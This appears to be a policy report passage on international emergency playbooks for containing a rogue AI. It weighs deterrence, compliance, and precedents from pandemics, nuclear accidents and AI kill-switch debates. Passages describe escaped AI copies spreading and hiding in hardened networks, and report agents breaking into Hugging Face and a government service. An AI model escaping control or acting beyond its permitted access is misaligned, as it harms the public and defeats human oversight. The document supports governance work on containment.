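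*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile in a nuclear standoff. The attacker must gain more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, the gain must exceed about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Destroying a data center would not disarm C, so if C had nuclear weapons and would really use them over a building, A would need an enormous gain to justify attacking.

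The paper's main claim is that the AGI race lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff, in which a state can survive by waiting. A state that waits while its rival builds AGI may lose everything, so it is under pressure to strike early. A state may feel the same pressure while a rogue AI spreads.

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes two further objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. First, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't credible. Second, he argues that making the threat anyway could create what he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost paranoidly for signs of a breakthrough. The first objection is weaker against a playbook, since A might need to hit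 only one building. The second is stronger, because an escaped AI could imitate the signs A was watching for.

#### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of the dangers critics describe come from a race to superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage in any case, and that MAIM would make this safer by having them explain their red lines, agree on increasingly severe responses, and gradually accept inspections. A state that hardened its project and rejected every warning would at least have made its intentions clear.

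They also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. MAIM is preemptive, so a state doesn't have to survive an attack and retaliate, or even be identified as the saboteur. It also doesn't need exact red lines, since vague American threats seem to have discouraged cyberattacks on the US power grid. They say that in most projections, fully automated AI research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. Abecassis considers a much faster takeoff plausible.

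The first reply is good and also applies to a playbook. If A might attack C's data center anyway, both countries are better off having discussed it first. The other replies apply less well. An escalation ladder that gives C several chances to back down may work over months, but an escaped AI could spread at every step. Anonymous sabotage would be especially dangerous during an incident, because C would not know whether A or the rogue AI had attacked it. A vague threat may discourage C from approaching a red line, but C's duty officer has to know exactly what to switch off.

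Military force is therefore a poor response when a nuclear power refuses to cooperate. It might work against a weaker host country, but then the playbook would constrain small countries that rent out servers more than the two countries at the center of AI development.

#### Safer from attack, harder to shut down

Some of the remedies for MAIM's instability would make a rogue AI harder to contain. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would back up the promise by concealing, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A government that doesn't fear a sudden attack has less reason to launch one. But if an AI escaped inside a dispersed and hardened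 network, even the network's owner could have trouble finding and stopping every copy.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, instead leans toward keeping data centers exposed. It raises the possibility of banning them in bunkers or on submarines, and asks how states could move from threatening sabotage to a coordinated "Off Switch". An agreement to keep facilities exposed has its own danger if it is incomplete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

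The two aims are partly compatible. C could protect a data center against foreign hackers and still keep a manual disconnect inside for its own staff. Dispersal and secrecy are harder to reconcile with a playbook, because C's officials would have more sites to shut down and foreign governments would know about fewer of them.

### Making refusal less likely

If most advanced chips are in a few countries, the playbook needs fewer participants. According to Scher and colleagues, most frontier AI development is centered in the United States and China, and a coalition led by both could probably bring in nearly everyone else. In the model, reducing the number of states from ten to two lowers the required trust from 0.90 to 0.40.

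This advantage is real, but the problem is less concentrated than the argument implies, because an escaped AI could run on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies in many countries could afford. The two indispensable states also distrust each other intensely. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so *p* could be even lower than 0.40.

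A more hopeful argument is that a rogue AI threatens its host first. If shutting down the copies in its own data centers were worth more to C than the cost, regardless of what other states did, C would comply without any assurance that they would too. A private benefit of only 2, half the cost, would still lower the minimum *p* for ten states from 0.90 to about 0.84.

The incidents so far don't support this argument very well. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers while they broke into Hugging Face, and another of the company's models entered an Australian government service from outside. An AI that depends on C's electricity and chips might have reason to leave C alone and cause trouble elsewhere, in which case C would be acting against the AI to protect other countries at its own expense.

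Governments could reduce the risk of bearing the losses alone by shutting down their data centers in turn. If each state can see what the earlier ones did, the last gives up 4 for a certain gain of 10, so it complies. The state before it can foresee this and complies too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier state. Governments could also divide the shutdown into four stages, each with a loss of 1, so that a state abandoned after the first stage would lose 1 instead of 4. But if checking each stage took six hours, the three pauses would give the AI 18 hours. Any installations still able to copy themselves would increase eightfold in that time if they doubled every six hours.

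Verifying a shutdown should be easier than verifying a limit on AI development. To enforce a limit, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing, and Scher and colleagues expect them to need ongoing physical access at first. Confirming that a site is isolated mainly requires checking that its connections are closed. Neither check would find a site that C hadn't declared.

If all the copies are in C, a reciprocal shutdown of unaffected data centers in A would look fair but accomplish little. Compensating C makes more sense. If other governments paid half of C's costs, *c* would fall from 4 to 2, and the *p* required in a two-state agreement would drop from 0.40 to 0.20. Mueller cautions that promised rewards have credibility problems too, and finds that they work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behavior. A standing fund would therefore reassure C more than a promise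 to discuss payment afterward.

The last proposal is to ask C to act only on its own soil, using its own staff. This is consistent with the Tallinn Manual's rule that a state may control the cyber infrastructure on its territory, and it keeps foreign technicians out of sensitive buildings. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that C may already have a legal duty to act. Under human rights law, states must protect people from threats to life, including threats from their territory to people abroad, and the paper extends this duty to a rogue AI. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court's view that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad. A court ruling would come far too late to help contain the AI, but the duty could help C's ministers justify a shutdown at home.

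However, giving foreigners less access also gives them less assurance that the servers are offline. If A and B have only C's word for it, they may hesitate to isolate their own. As a reasonable compromise, C's technicians could do the work while sensors installed beforehand reported only whether each connection was open. This would suit commercial data centers best, because a secret military site would have no such sensors unless C had already admitted that it existed.

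## How governments have behaved under agreed emergency procedures

The objection about defection depends on whether states keep emergency commitments when doing so is against their interests. The compliance model can show how much trust a playbook needs, but not how much trust governments deserve. No government has ever shut down its data centers under an international agreement, so the evidence has to come from simulations, emergency rules on other subjects, and what the US and British governments did about AI in 2026. Most of these cases tested easier actions, such as reporting an accident or answering a telephone, than those country C would have to take.

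### A cyberattack with several suspects

In a RAND exercise about rogue AI, American players' willingness to work with China depended heavily on who they thought had attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The sessions had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Seventeen of these 50 were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth session, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

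In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, which have spread through systems worldwide and started taking control of factories.

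If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilize against China while asking it to isolate servers. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them toward more aggressive options.

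Once they had confirmation of a rogue AI, players in all four sessions said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to be already in place, because diplomacy would be hard to set up in the time available. They still didn't trust China, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the crisis.

Supporters of a playbook can point out that the players asked for much of what a playbook contains, including a detailed response plan made before the crisis. But the players were willing to cooperate with China against the AI only because the game's designers told them, after a week, that the AI was responsible. In the doubling example, a week allows 28 doublings, more than the world's hardware could support. A real committee would spend that week in the same position as the players in the first turn, with China still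 a suspect.

The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone drafting a playbook, because a government could agree to isolate a data center based on what its servers were doing and leave the question of blame until later. But in every session the players questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and they wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first.

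The exercise closely resembles the decision C would face, because the players were discussing American infrastructure. But they only had to recommend a shutdown, without losing servers or answering to voters. Nobody played the Chinese leadership. Smith and colleagues summarize the discussions without counting how many players favored each response, so the exercise can't show how likely compliance would be.

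### Travel bans and the International Health Regulations

Governments already have something like a playbook for epidemics. The International Health Regulations, which bound 196 states when COVID-19 appeared, require a government to assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours and, if it might be an international emergency, to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24. WHO can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, which aren't binding. But a state that goes further and significantly disrupts travel or trade is supposed to have scientific grounds and to explain them to WHO within 48 hours of acting.

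In three major emergencies, WHO advised against general travel bans, and many states imposed restrictions anyway:

| Emergency | States that restricted travel beyond WHO's advice |
|---|---|
| 2009, H1N1 influenza | About a quarter |
| 2014, Ebola in West Africa | About 30% |
| 2020, COVID-19 | Nearly all |

The figure for 2009 comes from the political scientist Catherine Worsnop and includes some trade restrictions. The figure for Ebola comes from Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare, who found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded the advice. In 2020, the United States announced a ban on most foreign travelers from China the day after WHO advised against such measures. By late April, all 217 destinations that the UN's tourism agency tracked had travel restrictions. Not all of these were clear breaches, because the rules allow stricter measures with a good justification, and WHO had conceded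 by then that a short restriction might gain time.

Three emergencies are too few to establish a trend, and the diseases were very different. But compliance was worst in the emergency that frightened governments most, which is discouraging because a rogue AI would frighten them too. WHO also could not make governments comply. Wilkinson and colleagues, in a paper for Chatham House, cite this lack of enforcement as one reason the COVID-19 response broke up into national policies, along with disputes about the origin of the virus and the politicization of expertise. Officials in A, B and C could easily have similar disputes about where an AI came from.

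However, these governments broke with the procedure by doing too much. Much of the harm from a travel ban falls on foreigners, whereas isolating a data center would harm C's own hospitals and companies. The closest equivalent to a travel ban would be A and B cutting all their network connections to C after hearing that it had a rogue AI. The record therefore gives more reason to expect A and B to overreact in this way than to expect C to refuse to isolate a data center.

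The lockdowns of 2020 are a better comparison for a shutdown at home. Many governments closed their own schools, shops and factories for weeks, at enormous cost, mainly because their own citizens were dying. No international rule required them to. This gives some reason to expect a government to order a shutdown if a rogue AI hosted in its country threatens that country, but little reason to expect one if the AI is attacking somebody else.

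#### What happens to the country that reports first

Travel bans also penalize countries for reporting outbreaks. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and the government reported it to WHO. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the day the news became public, and dozens of countries imposed restrictions within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had already reached Europe.

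A government that watched this might well decide to wait next time. Governments already had this worry from earlier experience. India suffered heavy losses in trade and tourism after reporting plague in 1994, and China was slow to disclose the SARS outbreak that began in 2002. When governments revised the Regulations in 2005, they tried to protect countries that report from unnecessary restrictions.

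It is harder to show that punishing one report delays the next. Countries also report late because they have too few laboratories, or because local officials hide bad news from the capital. South Africa is a counterexample, because its scientists openly reported two more Omicron variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. They were used to sharing sequences with researchers abroad, so the decision to report depended less on ministers.

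The 2005 revision also lets WHO act on information from sources other than the government concerned. WHO first learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, and then asked China to verify it. A playbook that accepted reports from victims could also accept them from cloud companies and researchers. It could also limit what other states may do to a country that reports promptly, for example by ruling out a general ban on its cloud companies. The limit would be hard to enforce, as South Africa found, but C could at least cite it when objecting to a ban.

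The duty to report an outbreak is fairly similar to A's duty to tell B and C that one of its companies has lost control of an AI. In both cases, the government reveals an embarrassing problem at home and trusts others not to overreact. Outbreak reporting is less similar to C's part, because it doesn't require a country to switch anything off.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

Talking by telephone is the easiest commitment to keep in any emergency procedure, yet the United States and China have often failed to do it. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Three years earlier, the two countries had agreed on a hotline between their leaders, but for hours US officials couldn't get anyone senior in Beijing to take their calls.

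The United States and China added a direct line between their defense ministries in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that hotline calls to China had rung for hours in what seemed to be an empty room. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China canceled planned talks between senior commanders. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

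These problems were political rather than technical. Chinese officers generally can't speak for their country in a crisis until the leadership has decided what to say. Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure, and some Chinese officials believe that reliable crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. All of these problems could arise in an AI incident. If A's agent had broken into a Chinese hospital system, Beijing might treat the incident as an attack and refuse to discuss it when A needed help finding the copies.

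Communication has sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, spoke with his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and their defense ministers spoke the following April. But whether governments accepted or refused calls depended on the politics of the moment, which makes such calls unreliable for a response that has to begin within hours.

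Washington and Moscow made communication more routine. Operators on their leaders' hotline, established in 1963, exchange test messages every hour. In 1988 the two countries also opened centers, staffed around the clock, to exchange notifications of events such as missile launches. When Russia suspended its participation in the last major nuclear arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate agreement. A duty officer who sends and receives messages every day needs no political decision to pick up the phone. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. For the new incident channel, that would mean regular test messages and reports of minor incidents.

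Answering a phone is very different from isolating a data center, because C would lose almost nothing by taking the call but a great deal by acting on it. The hotline failures are still relevant because a playbook would depend on prompt communication, and China declined to talk when it had much less to lose than it would in a shutdown.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

The rules on nuclear accidents have a better record. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident only on the evening of April 28, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout that morning. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify other states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of an accident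 that could release significant radiation across a border, and to say when, where and how it happened.

Cold War tensions had blocked binding conventions of this kind. Chatham House attributes the change partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to the disaster itself, which made a cross-border threat to life impossible to ignore. The new duty was also fairly light, since a state had to admit to an accident but didn't have to close a reactor or let foreign inspectors in.

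After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the first day. Its neighbors weren't entirely satisfied, and South Korea complained the next month when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea without adequate warning. But Japan met its basic duty to report during a severe accident, while also dealing with an earthquake and a tsunami.

The convention has worked less well when a government preferred to say nothing. In autumn 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread across Europe. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The convention also lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A playbook might need a similar exemption to win the agreement of countries with military AI programs, and it would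 then miss the kind of incident those countries would most want to hide.

The convention is easier to enforce because radiation crosses borders and sets off other countries' instruments, so a government that hides a large release will probably be found out within days. An escaped AI may not leave a comparable trace, particularly if it spreads slowly, so a government would have a better chance of keeping it secret than the Soviet Union did with its accident.

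The notification duty therefore resembles A's position more than C's. The closure of Chernobyl's other reactors is a closer match for a government switching off its own infrastructure partly to protect its neighbors. The Soviet authorities restarted the three surviving reactors in 1986 and 1987 because they needed the electricity. Ukraine's parliament later voted to close them, then reversed itself in 1993 during an energy shortage. In 1995, Ukraine agreed with the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000, in return for grants and loans. The last reactor shut down in December 2000, more than fourteen years after the explosion.

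Ukraine gave up a valuable plant that its neighbors feared once other governments had promised to share the cost, which is encouraging evidence for compensation. The delay is discouraging, but a permanent closure is a much greater sacrifice than twelve hours of isolation. Part of the delay also came from arguments about money, which a standing compensation fund could settle beforehand.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

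Lieu supports his kill switch bill by citing the Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, the order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. It was the first time the government had enforced export controls against an AI model already in use.

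The government claimed that a trusted partner had shown how to get around the models' safeguards and produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew about it and that competing models had it too. There was no independent technical standard for settling the dispute. The legal basis was also doubtful, because it is unclear whether letting someone abroad use a model over the internet counts as an export.

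Foreign governments appear to have had no notice. No public account describes the US government alerting an ally before the order took effect. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, published by NEPIC, an industry group in northeast England, says the order cut off the UK "without any warning". NEPIC was writing for businesses, so its account doesn't rule out a private warning to the UK government.

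The episode shows that a government can act quickly against one of its own leading companies, even on disputed evidence. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would shut down American data centers to protect other countries. The order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. Rozenshtein also describes open political hostility toward Anthropic, which may have made the decision easier. Anthropic still controlled the models, so it could turn off access without disconnecting a data center.

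Anthropic's customers had little recourse because its standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, let the company suspend a service without liability if the law prohibits providing it. Most technology contracts have similar clauses. These clauses would help a playbook, since a cloud company in C with such a contract would have less reason to fear lawsuits for obeying a lawful order.

The order may also have made other governments more suspicious of emergency shutdowns. NEPIC warns British firms that hosting a model in the UK wouldn't protect them from a kill switch used elsewhere. If C's officials remember June 2026, they may wonder whether the next urgent warning from Washington concerns a rogue AI or a dispute with a company. Giving allies some notice would have done the United States little harm and might have made a later warning easier to believe.

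### Why the UK government refused a kill switch

In the summer of 2026, members of both houses of the British Parliament proposed giving ministers the power to switch off an AI in an emergency. In *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill, the Labour MP sought "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems running in them. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the power would cover AI that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed his own amendment, called such a power a "vital safety net".

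On September 11, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's fuller account, in which a spokesperson said that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect Britain, because it would still face superintelligences built in the United States.

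This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, but it doesn't fully answer the proposal. Sobel's amendment would have let ministers shut down a data center or an AI system inside it. If copies of a rogue AI were running on servers near London, a shutdown there would stop those copies whatever happened in other countries. That might not be enough, but Britain would need that power to do its share under a playbook.

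The refusal also wasn't defection, because Britain had not promised anyone that it would shut down its data centers. Parliament could still have passed the amendment, although the government's opposition made that unlikely. The power closely resembles the one in C's decision, but the circumstances were very different, since ministers were declining it during a normal week in September. They might act very differently in an emergency. But without clear legal authority, they would have to find some other basis for a shutdown order while the AI was running.

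The Cabinet Office's reasoning resembles the assurance problem. If that problem was the real obstacle, an international agreement should make the power more attractive. The government's later statements give some support to this reading. In his October speech as minister for AI, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models made it impossible to be "an isolated island" and that no country could meet the challenge alone.

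Ministers were open to some new powers over AI. Days before the refusal, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. In October, the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalize companies that refused. Elle Smith (2026) criticizes the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* because Parliament would have little chance to scrutinize it and because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Inspections could help detect a dangerous AI, but they wouldn't give a minister authority to disconnect one.

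On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". One is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and another includes developers reporting incidents quickly. The announcement leaves open who would step in and whether any country would have to shut down a data center within its borders.

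British law might also complicate the reporting. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the October changes would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If that restriction covered warnings about a rogue AI, Britain would need a different legal route to alert China.

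## The objection that playbooks give false assurance and draw effort from prevention

Some critics would object to a playbook even if every country that signed it fully intended to carry it out, because having the agreement could make an incident more likely. Ministers might believe that an untested plan will work and stop asking what their country's AI developers are doing. Developers might release riskier agents because they expect governments to catch any that escape. The diplomats, engineers and money that went into the playbook would also be unavailable for prevention.

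These problems need separate remedies, since a realistic drill could correct a minister's overconfidence but wouldn't change a developer's incentives or free diplomats to work on prevention. Critics have rarely made these arguments about an international playbook, so most of the reasoning and nearly all of the evidence come from work on oil spills, pandemics and climate policy, and from general AI safety research.

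### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Let *p* be the chance of a loss-of-control incident without a playbook and *L* the average loss from one, so that the expected loss is p × L. Suppose a playbook reduces the loss from each incident by a fraction *e* but raises the chance of an incident by *d*. The expected loss is now (p + d) × (1 − e) × L. The playbook does net harm if this is more than p × L, which happens when

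d > p × e/(1 − e).

If *p* is 2%, an invented figure, the break-even points are:

| Reduction in loss (*e*) | Increase in risk that cancels the benefit (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 80% | 8 percentage points |

The less effective a playbook is, the smaller the increase in risk that would make it do more harm than good. If a playbook prevents only 5% of the loss from an incident, an increase in the risk of an incident from 2% to just over 2.1% cancels the benefit, and nobody could measure so small a change. A playbook that prevented 80% of the loss would still be worth having if incidents became four times as likely.

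But a plan that everybody knows is weak shouldn't change behavior much, because people respond to how well they think a plan works. Suppose developers believe that the playbook prevents a fraction *b* of the loss, and relax their precautions until they think the expected loss is back where it started. The chance of an incident then rises from *p* to *p*/(1 − *b*), and the expected loss increases whenever *b* is greater than *e*, the fraction the playbook really prevents. If it prevents 5% of the loss but developers believe it prevents 20%, the chance of an incident rises from 2% to 2.5% and the expected loss goes up by about 19%. If they had known the true figure, the expected loss would have stayed the same. Real developers would probably relax less than this, but the example suggests that overstating what a playbook can do is more dangerous than having a weak one.

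### Fantasy documents

In 1989, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, the sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska to study the response. In the town of Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, but Clarke said they read like "fantasy documents". The phrase became the central idea of his book *Mission Improbable* (1999), which covers plans for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear war. He argues that such plans have no chance of working, but that organizations and the public value them as symbols of control.

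The Alaskan plans were full of precise figures. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a commentary from the time of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, Clarke recalls that the industry claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons, or 200,000 barrels. For a spill of 4,000 barrels, the plans assumed that skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels at sea and that workers would recover another 1,500 from the shore, a total of 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would have considered 20% a success, and he wrote that no response on open water had ever recovered that much. The planners had taken assumptions about small spills in sheltered water, where a cleanup can work, and applied them to big spills with little change. Government officials approved the plans without requiring realistic tests.

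Playbook drafters could easily make the same mistake. Security teams know how to isolate a hacked server, and a playbook might assume that the same steps would work on an AI running in thousands of places. The document would look just as thorough if that assumption were wrong. Negotiation could make this worse. In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) notes that fantasy documents come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and others, not only from the schemes of powerful elites. A would want fast action and C would want to protect its sovereignty, so any text they both signed might be vaguest about who switches off what.

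It is less clear that fantasy documents cause harm. According to Guillén, Clarke sometimes says that such plans have no effect on how organizations work and sometimes that they reduce vigilance, learning and prevention. Guillén suspects the second claim is right, but wanted better support for it. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning helped. Clarke's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a playbook that nobody has rehearsed on a working data center, but a weak reason to have no playbook at all.

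Complacency could also affect the people who have to carry out the plan. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from past disasters, argues that humans make poor backups for automated systems because people stop paying attention when they aren't actively in control. One example is an accident involving an Uber self-driving car, where footage from inside showed that the safety driver was poorly placed to take over. The driver was already in the car, while a duty officer in C might wait ten years for a call about a rogue AI.

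### The best-prepared countries in 2019

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether countries that look prepared do better. In October 2019, just before it began, three organizations published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. On February 26, 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a White House briefing and pointed out that the United States was number one. The index had also concluded that no country was fully prepared, so first place meant only that the United States had scored higher than the others.

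Early COVID-19 results did not match the index's rankings. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly rich countries by cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of May 15, 2020. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands, third on the index, last. New Zealand, 35th on the index, came first. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the index was not correlated with deaths or with how quickly countries detected the disease.

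These comparisons were premature, because the virus had barely reached some countries by May 2020. Abbey and colleagues' data also included an impossible recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom for longer. At first, higher scores went with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths per person (−0.55).

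Well-prepared countries also looked worse because they recorded a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that rich countries recorded about 75% of these deaths through 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and older people are more likely to die of the disease.

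Some of the same researchers had already adjusted for both problems. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 183 countries. It compared each country's figure with the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate. Before this age adjustment, excess deaths had no clear relationship with the index. Afterward, countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.39). However, the result disappeared when the researchers used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths. The team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organizations behind the index, and its main analysis used the 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic had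 started.

Among the index's components in that study, having emergency preparedness and response plans correlated modestly with lower deaths (−0.27). Exercising the plans had a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant (−0.12), while government effectiveness correlated much more strongly (−0.60). A plan might therefore be mainly a sign of a competent government, which would have done fairly well anyway.

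*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but richer countries had both higher scores and fewer deaths. In separate analyses of advanced and emerging economies, the relationship was no longer significant in most years.

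The adjusted studies undermine the early claim that preparedness made no difference or even backfired. They don't show that written plans saved many lives, and none of them measured whether a high score made governments complacent.

### Plans that governments didn't use

The United States had several pandemic plans in 2020. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, White House staff wrote a playbook listing questions to ask and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak. The Trump administration didn't follow it, and officials said newer plans had replaced it. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that starts in China. The draft report that October described equipment shortages and confusion about which agency was in charge. Both problems appeared again a few months later. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness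 and fewer COVID deaths*, how well the United States used its tools was one factor that hampered its results.

Britain's experience is better evidence of false assurance. In 2016 the government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. It still hadn't finished acting on most of the exercise's 22 lessons when COVID-19 arrived. Yet the official inquiry into the pandemic found that people in Britain and abroad had widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. The main national strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and ministers largely abandoned it within weeks.

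Both governments had plans and had found some of the gaps in them through rehearsals. An AI playbook could fail in the same way, particularly if a new government takes office between the signing and the incident. Pre-authorization would help a little, because C's duty officer could act without waiting for a new cabinet to find the playbook.

### Whether a backstop makes people careless

Economists call it *moral hazard* when protection from losses encourages people to take more risk. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose mistakes a computer system can undo automatically. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often, because the developers gain the speed while others deal with the constant corrections. The argument concerns everyday errors, and it would apply to an AI's escape only if developers expected containment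 to work.

The best-known evidence concerns car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars led to riskier driving, which canceled nearly all the benefit. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), an AI paper that briefly reviews this research, describes the offset from seat belts as partial, which means they still save lives on balance. It also cites similar findings about helmets in youth ice hockey. But careless drivers may be hurt in their own crashes, while most of the harm from a careless AI developer could fall on other people.

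Developers who already ignore that harm can't become much less cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms spending heavily on safety may fall behind rivals that put speed first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers a different kind of protection, in which society depends on an AI company too much to let it fail. Such companies may take excessive risks, but the evidence is mixed.

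Governments may be more likely than developers to relax. A minister reluctant to restrict a profitable industry could cite the playbook as proof that the risk is under control. Congressman Lieu's argument for his kill switch bill, that brakes allow cars to go fast, presents this effect as an advantage, which it would be if the brakes worked.

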